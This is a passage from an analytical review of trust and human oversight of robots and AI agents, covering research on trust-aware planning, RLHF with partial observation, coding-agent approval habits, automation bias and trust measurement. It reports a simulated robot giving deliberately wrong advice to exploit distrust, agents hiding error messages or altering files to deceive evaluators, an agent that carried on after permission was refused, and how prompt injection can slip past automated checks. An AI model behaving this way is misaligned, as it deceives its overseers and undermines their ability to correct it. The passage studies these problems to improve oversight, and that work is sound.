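In *Planning with Trust*, low trust is an obstacle because people stop the robot. A planner can also exploit low trust if it can predict what a distrustful person will do. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that scans 15 sites for threats and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each one. Wearing the gear takes time, but going without it risks injury.

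The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to her trust. Guo and colleagues compare two models of what she does when she does not follow it. In the *disuse* model, she relies only on her own information. In the *reverse psychology* model, she does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Research on how people treat each other has reported people doing the opposite, but the simulation had no human participants, so it does not show that people respond to robots this way.

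Suppose a person's trust in the robot is one-third and the robot has found a threat. If she practises reverse psychology, she wears gear one time in three when the robot recommends it and two times in three when the robot recommends going without. A robot rewarded only for the mission therefore deliberately gives the wrong advice, to go without. When she sees that the advice was wrong, her trust falls, which makes her still more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends. With the simulation's settings, trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29 after one such failure and to 0.26 after a second. Very low trust is about as useful to this robot as very high trust, because both make her predictable.

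The proposed remedy is a *trust-seeking reward*, which adds a bonus whenever the robot's action raises trust. The bonus shrinks from site to site. The next table gives average results for an accurate robot when trust starts at 0.33. The costs combine time and injury, so lower is better.

| How the robot plans | Cost if people do the opposite | Cost if people use their own judgement | Final trust |
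|---|---|---|---|
| For the mission, expecting reverse psychology | 768 | 809 | 0.22 |
| The same, with the trust bonus | 833 | 763 | 0.35 |
| For the mission, expecting disuse | 878 | 711 | 0.48 |

The robot in the last row always gives honest advice, because it gains nothing by lying to someone who would otherwise use her own judgement. Final trust depends only on how often the advice is right, so the gap between 0.35 and 0.48 suggests that the robot with the bonus still gave a lot of deliberately wrong advice. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus made almost no difference to the cost (801 instead of 798).

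Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the manipulation returns at the last site. The bonus is too small to prevent it late in the mission. By their formula, the bonus is worth 30 points at the first site, 0.5 at the tenth and 0.04 at the fifteenth, while lying about a threat that is certain to be present saves about 16 points on average when trust is one-third.

A larger bonus could keep the robot honest for longer in this simulation. But the robot gains trust only when its advice matches what the person finds at the site, and good advice can look wrong afterwards. Suppose an injury lost 1,000 points instead of 100, and the chance of a threat were 5%. Wearing gear would then be the better choice, with an average loss of 50.6 points compared with 56.2 without it. But 19 times in 20 there would be no threat, and advice to wear gear would look wrong. The first-site bonus would average 28.7 points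 if the robot advised against gear and only 1.5 if it advised wearing it, so a planner that sought trust would advise against it. The bonus removes the incentive to be distrusted, but it can also create an incentive to say what will probably look right.

### Enough trust instead of more

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose instead that teams of people and robots, such as those that search dangerous buildings, keep trust good enough for the task, which they call *satisficing* trust. The level required changes with the situation. If trust falls short, the team can raise it, or it can lower the requirement by giving a person more control. If a robot's abilities no longer suit the task, the team should reduce trust, for example with a timely warning. A person would control an unreliable drone near civilians more closely, but could let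 a slow rover map an empty building by itself.

With this target, a robot has no reason to push trust above the level it needs. Giving a person more control also deals with a shortfall without changing anyone's beliefs. But the comparison between actual and required trust leaves out trustworthiness. Suppose a task requires a trust of 0.90, measured as the expected rate of success:

| Supervisor's trust | Robot's actual success rate | Appropriate response |
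|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.95 | Show her evidence that the robot is reliable |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | Give her more control, or improve the robot |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | Warn her, and give her more control |

A robot that estimates only her trust would treat the first two cases alike. If it raised her trust to 0.90 in both, it would help in the first and create overtrust in the second. In the third case it would do nothing, because her trust already meets the requirement. Webb and Hunt also say a team should monitor the robot's capabilities, so their framework could distinguish these cases, but only with an independent measure of performance.

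Some of their methods for raising trust have little to do with performance, such as apologizing, making promises, staying close to the person and moving in step with her. Evidence on apologies and promises is mixed. In an earlier experiment with 22 participants, Webb and others found that changes in trust correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most, and they suggest that such synchrony may also build trust. A robot that walked in step with its supervisor to raise her trust could become more trusted without getting better at its job, and the extra trust would be unwarranted.

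Nobody has yet tested Webb and Hunt's conceptual framework as a whole. It would also be harder to apply in a large fleet, because giving a supervisor of forty robots more control takes up her time, while an apology takes up almost none. A system designed to save her attention would therefore tend to apologize instead.

### Training that rewards appearances

Many language models are trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare examples of a system's behaviour and training makes the behaviour they prefer more likely. The usual mathematics assumes that these people see everything relevant. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when they see only part of it, such as a log of an agent's work.

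Let *J* be the true average value of what a system does, and *J*obs the average value it appears to have to the evaluator, given what she sees and believes. With unlimited comparisons and observations that contain no randomness, ordinary RLHF favours the behaviour with the highest *J*obs. Let *E*⁺ be the average amount by which she overestimates the system's results, counting underestimates as zero, and *E*⁻ the average amount by which she underestimates them. Then

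*J*obs − *J* = *E*⁺ − *E*⁻

If no behaviour both looks best and is best, the one that looks best has a higher *J*obs and a lower *J* than the one that is best. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for it, so the right side must be larger too, which means that *E*⁺ is higher, *E*⁻ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in *E*⁺ *deceptive inflation*, where the evaluator overestimates the system more and the system looks better. They call the fall in *E*⁻ *overjustification*, where the evaluator underestimates the system less but the system gets worse results.

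In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent installs software and can suppress the error messages. The values below are invented. The installation works half the time, and the agent can't tell beforehand whether it will.

| What the agent does | Value if it works | Value if it fails | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 10 | −4 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 10 | −6 | 2 | 3.5 |

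When the log shows neither success nor failure, this evaluator thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure, worth −6, or never tried, worth 0. She therefore values such a log at −3, so hiding errors looks better to her than showing them. If she put the chance of a hidden failure above two-thirds, showing errors would look better.

An evaluator who trusts silent logs too much rewards concealment, but too much suspicion leads her to reward padding instead. In a second example, an installation leaves no message when it succeeds. If the evaluator assumes that silence means the agent did nothing, training favours a long log that she would rather not read. Padding is a serious problem for someone with forty agents, since it uses up the time she needs for checking.

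The theorem describes the outcome of ideal training and does not predict how often real training reaches it. But *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) summarises several experiments published in 2024 that found similar behaviour. Denison and colleagues describe a language model that altered a file without the knowledge of a simulated evaluator, which then wrongly concluded that the model had completed a checklist. Wen and colleagues found that models could mislead real people with limited time or expertise into overrating answers to questions and computer programs. These studies show that the problem can occur in real models, but the models they tested are now old, so the results give no reliable estimate of how common it is in current systems.

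### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers could interpret an evaluator's feedback correctly if they knew what she believed when she gave it. Lang and Forré give an example from 2017, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because the hand appeared to be holding it. Ordinary training treats this as approval of putting the hand in front of the ball. With a model of the evaluators' beliefs, training could treat the same feedback as approval of grasping.

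Lang and colleagues represent an evaluator's beliefs as probabilities over everything that might have happened, and show that even a perfect model of those beliefs may not be enough to infer what she values from her feedback. Suppose a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. She thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and values the installation at 10. Her feedback is consistent with a value of 10 for each possibility, but equally consistent with 0 for a success without suppression and 20 for a success with it. A system trained on the second interpretation would hide errors even though its developers had modelled her beliefs correctly.

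They tested the idea on four versions of the two installation examples, with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback still allowed more than one interpretation. They also prove that when the feedback allows only one interpretation, small enough errors in the model of the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

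Nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a complicated task, so Lang and Forré describe beliefs by a few *features*, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Each feature has a true strength and a strength that the evaluator believes it has. Her rating is then

rating = Σ believed strength of each feature × how much she values it

With enough ratings and a model of her beliefs, developers could work out how much she values each feature and apply those values to the features' true strengths. If she believes the ball was grasped (a strength of 1) and rates the attempt 10, she values grasping at 10. An attempt that only looked like a grasp has a true strength of 0, so it scores 0.

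This works only if her beliefs vary enough. If she always believes that a grasped ball is also undamaged, a rating of 10 isn't enough to tell how much she values each feature. Lang and Forré show that the model need not match her beliefs exactly, as long as it can represent every set of values and ratings that her real beliefs allow. Their paper is theoretical, but it includes a preliminary proposal to build such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model.

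Developers would still need to find out what actually happened, since correct values are of little use if nobody can tell whether the hand grasped the ball. Developers can use a model of the evaluator's beliefs to correct her feedback, but a system that planned with that model could choose whatever she was most likely to misjudge. The robot in the simulation by Guo and colleagues used its model of a distrustful person in much the same way.

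### Trust as a target

A measure of trust can rise without any rise in trustworthiness, and this becomes more likely once a system is rewarded for raising the measure. Suppose a payment agent is right 90% of the time and reviewers notice half of its mistakes, so they accept 95% of its work. Training could raise the acceptance rate by making the agent's mistakes less frequent or by making them harder to notice.

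| | Correct work | Mistakes noticed | Work accepted | Accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 1 in 2 | 95% | 5% |
| Half as many mistakes | 95% | 1 in 2 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Mistakes harder to notice | 90% | 1 in 10 | 99% | 9% |

Training that rewards acceptance favours the last row, although it nearly doubles the share of work that is accepted but wrong. A drop in acceptance also becomes a weaker warning that the agent has got worse. If the agent later made mistakes 20% of the time, acceptance would fall from 95% to 90% under the original conditions, but only from 99% to 98% once the mistakes were harder to notice.

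As a possible remedy, Lang and colleagues mention combining easy evaluations based on partial information with more demanding ones based on full information. If full evaluations catch every mistake, they would have to make up about 23% of the reward before making fewer mistakes earned more reward than hiding them. A supervisor who can fully evaluate only 5% of the work could get the same effect by giving each full evaluation about six times the weight of a partial one, as long as the agent can't tell which work she will fully evaluate.

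## How do people oversee software agents as trust grows?

Most trust models predict that people check a system less as it builds a good record. Researchers can test this prediction at large scale with coding agents, which write and run code for their users, because users choose how often the agent must ask for permission and the agent's software logs their choices.

### More auto-approval and more interruptions

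Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, users had to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

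Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they oversee agents and do not necessarily stop overseeing them. A new user approves each action in advance, so she rarely has a reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong. Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions with experience as a sign of active monitoring.

Anthropic acknowledges several other possible explanations. Because manual approval was the default, some users may have wanted auto-approval from the start but taken a while to set it up. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

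The users who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who don't. The auto-approval data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. People who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it that much. Suppose keen users auto-approve half of their sessions, cautious users auto-approve a tenth, and neither group ever changes its habits:

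| | Keen users | Cautious users | Average auto-approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among new users | 25% | 75% | 20% |
| Among those who reach 750 sessions | 75% | 25% | 40% |

The average doubles even though nobody's trust has changed. To rule this out, researchers would have to follow the same users over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

Neither of Anthropic's figures shows whether users caught harmful actions. Suppose a user interrupts 90 of 1,000 turns, and ten of the 1,000 include a harmful action. With the same 9% interruption rate, she would stop about one of the ten if she interrupted at random, but could stop all ten if she were good at spotting trouble.

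Anthropic had its model Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, hanging or excessive (17%). There is little sign in these reasons that users were mainly preventing harm. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

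Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presents this as greater autonomy with better results, but it also interprets more interruptions by customers as a good sign. Both interpretations may be right, so the number of interventions is a poor measure of oversight unless one also knows how many were needed.

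### What developers say they check

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. These developers set limits before a task, planned it with the agent, and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent work. This doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring.

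This may be partly because they gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were fairly easy to review. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

The developers took shortcuts when they reviewed an agent's work. Some assumed the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the code. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some skimmed the agent's output for anything odd. Some trusted the agent because they were working with unfamiliar technology. One developer said of an unfamiliar software library, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, but said they were no judge of the language.

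Trust of this kind doesn't come from a track record. It comes from the developer's inability to check, and skipping the check can even look sensible. If she knows the language so poorly that she would catch only one mistake in ten, the 2% threshold at which a $2 check for a $100 mistake pays off rises to 20%. She therefore has less reason to check, even though the agent is no more reliable. (She would do better to ask a colleague who knows the language.)

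Developers also have to decide whether to approve actions that leave no trace in the finished code, such as reading a password file. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files and 36% for using the internet or outside tools.

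Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than others to often approve at least one type of action without close review (61% versus 67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list the exact changes to each file, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and reading secrets.

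Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they made up for it with other safeguards. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. People who approve more actions this way may run into more incidents, so the difference doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless.

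In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked how people respond to permission requests. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them, and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. Just under a third paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, as the trust models predict.

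The risk of an action mattered more. About 77% checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Deadlines reduced checking. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing and ship the code if it passed a test.

Both surveys relied on self-reports from volunteers, who may be more careful in a questionnaire than at work. Approving an agent's actions without close review is also sometimes reasonable, for example when the agent works in an isolated environment with nothing valuable in it.

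### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when the suggestion is wrong. It can affect the first suggestion a person sees, especially if the suggestion looks plausible and the person has not yet formed a view.

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) tested whether people notice when an agent acting for them reveals private information. Each of 300 participants wrote a message for an imagined situation, then read an agent's version and said which they preferred. In one situation, they were answering their mother's question about work, and the agent's version revealed confidential information about their employer. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. Participants then rated how harmful each disclosure was, so the study judged their choices by the participants' own standards.

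Overall, 48% preferred the agent's version or considered both good. Harmful disclosure rose from 15.7% in people's own drafts to 38.4% counting only those who preferred the agent's version, or 55.0% also counting those who considered both good. Only 28% chose their own draft and mentioned privacy when explaining why. Most of the others judged the messages by qualities such as tone, so some who avoided the leak did so by chance.

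Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose messages that contained leaks, written by models that are now old. The results therefore show how often people miss a leak when there is one, but they can't be used to estimate how often current agents leak information. Participants also could not edit the agent's message, although people can in ordinary use.

Involving people at every step does not necessarily calibrate their trust. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both, or do neither. They said whether they trusted the plan and the execution to give a correct outcome. The researchers counted trust as calibrated when people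 trusted a good result or distrusted a bad one.

Taking part helped people fix imperfect plans and execution errors, which could improve the results. It did not make their trust better calibrated, possibly because the plans looked plausible even when they were wrong. It also increased mental effort, made people less confident in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

The choice of tasks makes the trust result hard to interpret. All three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with correct ones. If nobody edited the plans, a participant who distrusted only the high-risk plans would have appeared perfectly calibrated without reading any of them. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Still, the experiment shows that a person can improve an agent's work without getting better at judging when to trust the agent.

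### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests. It does not require trust, because a tired developer may click "approve" even for an agent she distrusts. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests.

Salerno and colleagues cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it, since most requests may deserve approval. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful and a developer refuses only the requests she recognises as harmful. If she reads every request and recognises 90% of the harmful ones, she approves 99.1% of requests. If she gets tired and reads only a third of them, she catches 30% of the harmful ones and approves 99.7%. She now lets through seven times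 as many harmful actions, but her approval rate has risen by only 0.6 percentage points.

She also gets little feedback to keep her attentive, because in 99 cases out of 100, reading the request carefully doesn't change the outcome.

A model that infers trust from behaviour would count fatigue as growing trust, and software using it might ask for permission even less often. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

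Fatigue and automation bias also call for different remedies. Sending a person fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but it won't help if she believes every plausible plan. Asking her to form her own view first may counter automation bias, but doing so for every request would wear her out.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents gradually weaken the abilities people need to oversee them. They start from the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared when they have to take over.

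Some researchers argue that a person using an agent has to pursue her own goal while also judging a rapid stream of plans and actions, so she falls back on shortcuts and quick approvals. As the agent does more of the work, she loses the skill and awareness she needs to judge it, or never acquires them if she is a beginner. If developers use her approvals to train the agent, they may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

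The evidence for the earlier steps is stronger than for the later ones. Dhanorkar and colleagues documented the shortcuts in interviews, though Passi co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely demanding, even though 83% said agents reduced their workload. But demanding work does not necessarily erode skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for the loss of skill mainly on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early studies of chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of the developer studies described here tested the same people's ability to catch errors before and after months of using agents.

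One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that people fail to adapt. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be successful adaptation, if they interrupt at the right moments.

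### Giving reasons before approving

Mitchell and colleagues propose that people think for themselves before they approve an important action. With *pre-commitment*, the user records her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. With *reasoning probes*, she answers a question, such as what assumption her approval rests on, at a high-stakes moment. *Action gating* makes the agent wait for explicit verification before taking a consequential step.

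Suppose an agent needs approval to delete unused tables from a database. With an ordinary prompt, the developer sees a plausible list of tables and an approve button. With pre-commitment, she first writes down which tables she believes are unused, then compares her list with the agent's. If the agent's list includes a table she left out, she has a specific reason to investigate.

This would help little with unfamiliar tasks, because someone who doesn't know the database has no view to record. Users who are required to give an explanation can also get into the habit of typing "looks fine" every time. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They present no test of their proposals with agents. They recommend combining the proposals with other measures, such as breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without AI.

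### Should a person approve every action?

Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because it believes they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It would rather judge oversight by whether people can effectively monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in this position, but the evidence on fatigue gives the position some support.

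In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions by one of three methods: approving each action, leaving the review to an AI model, or writing rules in advance about which consequences to allow. Approval was a weak safeguard, because people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the agent's task. But the rules people wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than either of the other methods. Replacing approval with a less tiresome method can therefore make oversight worse.

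Anthropic has since begun to replace most approvals with automated checks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a mode in which software allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, leaving the agent to look for another approach. The company says this caught more dangerous commands than manual review in its tests. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have failed to stop the dangerous action in 11% of cases. He worries more about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. If the check missed 11% of such attacks and each attempt were independent, 20 attempts would give an attacker about a 90% chance of getting at least one through.

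An agent that looks for another route after a refusal may get around the limit the person meant to set. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues about refusing several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but carried on with the task. The practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. Blocking one command does little if the agent can get the same forbidden result with another, so the check has to cover the result the refusal was meant to prevent as well as the command.

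Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that people need not approve every action. They recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, letting agents work freely within set limits, and grouping related changes for review. They differ from Anthropic mainly in expecting less from a person who is merely in a position to intervene, because she may no longer have the attention or skill to do it well.

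The time spent giving reasons depends on how many actions require them. If each reason takes 30 seconds, giving one for every action by the fleet of 40 agents, which takes 600 actions an hour, would require five hours of work per hour. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface appear irreversible. At that rate, about five of the 600 actions would need a reason, which would take less than three minutes. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of the actions, and the share would vary with the type of work. Some reversible actions can also do serious damage before anyone reverses them, so the supervisor would need to include those.

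A person who reviews an agent's requests could test whether she catches harmful ones by having someone plant errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries. Suppose 20 requests that should be refused, but would do no damage if run, are mixed in with the ordinary ones. If she refuses all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share she misses is about 14%. If she approves eight, she is missing roughly 40%, regardless of her overall approval or interruption rate. The planted requests must be as hard to spot as real harmful ones, and she must not be able to tell when she is being tested.

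## Does trust indicate safety or performance?

Planted errors test whether a supervisor catches bad actions, without asking her to rate her trust. Trust ratings are much easier to collect. They would be a reasonable substitute if people relied more on the systems they say they trust, if that reliance improved results, and if better average results meant fewer serious accidents. Researchers have mostly tested these three links separately, and each is weaker than it seems.

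### Do ratings predict reliance?

*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) collects 25 correlations between people's trust ratings and how often they used automation or agreed with it. The average correlation was 0.15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in reliance. If both quantities follow bell curves, someone with above-average trust has about a 55% chance of above-average reliance, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

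The individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Muir and Moray's study produced both the highest value and a negative one, −0.16, each from only six people. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) also describes the average correlation as quite low. It reports that when automation became more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's dependence on it.

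Newer studies have found similar results. In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) asked people what someone with given symptoms should do, showed them an AI's advice, and asked again. Among the 146 people whose first answer differed from the advice, switching to it correlated at 0.07 with a general tendency to trust technology, 0.24 with the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automated systems, and 0.35 with a new questionnaire on trust in that particular piece of advice. More specific questions seem to predict switching better. But people filled in the questionnaires after deciding, so some may have reported trust because they had just followed the advice.

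*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army study, found that trust ratings did not predict use of the automation.

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI. But within each of its three groups, which saw different explanations or none, the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). Both results can be right only if the groups differed enormously. That seems unlikely when only the explanation changed, so there may be a reporting error. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives identical figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust, which suggests that researchers use these terms loosely.

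One reason not to dismiss ratings altogether is that noisy measurements weaken correlations. If random error makes up 20% of the variation in the ratings and 50% of the variation in the behaviour, a true correlation of 0.24 will appear as 0.15.

The other is that Patton's correlations compare different people, whereas a supervisor with forty robots has to compare robots. Suppose Ana rates two robots at 6 and 7 out of 7, and Beth rates the same robots at 2 and 3. Both leave the lower-rated robot unwatched 50% of the time and the higher-rated one 70% of the time. Comparing the two women would suggest that trust is unrelated to reliance, even though each relies more on the robot she trusts more. Patton and Wickens found that trust and dependence both rose when reliability increased, which fits this pattern, but few of the studies tested for it directly.

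### Why ratings, behaviour and body signals disagree

Newer experiments support Lee and See's view that self-confidence and workload also affect how people use automation. In Patton's experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Ranes and colleagues found that a heavier workload made people comply more.

The instruments also measure different things. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) counts more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Kopka and colleagues report that the standard questionnaire tends to produce overly positive answers, and that most questionnaires ask how trustworthy a system seems. People may doubt that a system is trustworthy and still follow its advice.

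Eye movements measure oversight somewhat more directly than questionnaires do. Patton calculates an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, so people who trust more tend to look less. That average comes from three correlations in two studies, with 41 participants in total. It leaves out an experiment in which people clicked to see more information before accepting the automation's suggestion. The correlation there was positive, at 0.35, and including it would weaken the average to −0.14. Patton reasonably excluded it because clicking takes more effort than glancing, but any conclusion about "monitoring" then depends on what people have to do to monitor.

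Workload can also make gaze a misleading measure of trust. Patton describes an experiment by Karpinsky and colleagues in which people under a heavier workload looked at the automated task less and also trusted the automation less. Software that treated less looking as a sign of more trust would have recorded higher trust. Skin conductance and heart rate have the same problem, because a stressful task changes them whatever the person thinks of the machine.

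### Following a robot that had already failed

Under pressure, people can rely on a system even after seeing it perform badly, and their reliance can also differ from their trust ratings. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had each participant follow a guide robot in an ordinary task, then set off fire alarms and released artificial smoke. The participant had to choose whether to follow the robot out. All 26 did, although half had watched it guide them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up trials, the robot pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave by the way they had come in.

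The sample is small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot after seeing it fail, there would be about a 5% chance that all thirteen who had seen it fail would follow. But the direction of the result is hard to reconcile with the trust models, which all predict that a recent failure makes people less willing to rely on a machine. Computerworld (2016) reports that people lost trust in a robot that had made mistakes in other experiments without the emergency, so the urgency apparently explains the difference.

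It is less clear that the participants trusted the robot. Some may have taken it for official safety equipment, and some may have assumed that a university would not let them come to harm. In that case they had little at stake, and by the standard of Jacovi and colleagues their behaviour was not trust. The distinction may not matter much to a supervisor, because if people defer to a machine whenever an alarm is ringing, a log of its past failures will not protect them in an emergency.

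### Does relying more improve results?

Relying more on a system improves performance if the system is right more often than the person when they disagree. Patton notes that people often make the pair less accurate than the automation alone by rejecting correct recommendations. Ranes and colleagues found that participants who used the automation more got higher task scores, even though trust did not predict how much they relied on it.

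Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how trust in an AI related to reliance on its advice among 223 dermatologists. For each of 24 sets of skin lesion images, the doctors classified the lesion as benign or malignant, saw the AI's opinion, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong in some cases, and then gave a final answer. Trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance. Doctors who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both correct and incorrect.

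The doctors' accuracy rose by only one percentage point, and the study's counts show why:

| When doctor and AI disagreed | Cases | Doctor switched to the AI's answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 1,384 | 139 (10.0%) | 139 errors corrected |
| The AI was wrong | 569 | 82 (14.4%) | 82 errors introduced |

The net gain is 57 correct answers out of 5,352. If the doctors had always adopted the AI's answer, they would have gained 815. That would not justify blind obedience, since the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong. Nor could the doctors have reached the larger gain safely just by trusting the AI more, because in these disagreements they were slightly *more* likely to switch when the advice was bad. (On another measure, Küper and colleagues found that reliance was a little stronger for correct advice.)

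Trust ratings predict gains in accuracy even less well than they predict reliance. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, people compared faces with help from software. Their trust in AI did not correlate with how much of the possible improvement they each achieved with that help.

Good results in a laboratory may also disappear in practice. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021) describes AI systems that helped physicians find cancers in medical images during controlled experiments. In clinics, the systems raised costs without improving detection, and some patients had worse outcomes. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. If so, a test that a supervisor knows about may not measure her usual vigilance.

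### When the average improves and the worst cases do not

The last link, from performance to safety, can fail even if everyone's numbers are accurate. For example, a hospital's robots might make 10,000 corridor crossings a month. Most of their failures are minor, such as blocking a doorway, but a few are severe, such as hitting a patient. An upgrade removes four-fifths of the minor failures but none of the severe ones. The supervisor notices the improvement and watches fewer crossings. For simplicity, this example assumes that she prevents every failure in the crossings she watches.

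| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures, before any intervention | 500 | 100 |
| Severe failures, before any intervention | 10 | 10 |
| Share of crossings she watches | 50% | 10% |
| Minor failures she misses | 250 | 90 |
| Severe failures she misses | 5 | 9 |
| Crossings that end well | 97.5% | 99.0% |

The robots' overall success rate on crossings has risen, and her trust has risen with it, but the number of patients hit has almost doubled. If a minor failure costs $10 and a severe one $100,000, monthly harm rises from about $500,000 to $900,000.

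If she had kept a separate estimate for each kind of failure, she would have seen that she had no reason to stop watching for severe ones, because the robots' record on those had not changed. But severe failures are rare, so a supervisor who relies on what she observes learns mostly about minor ones.

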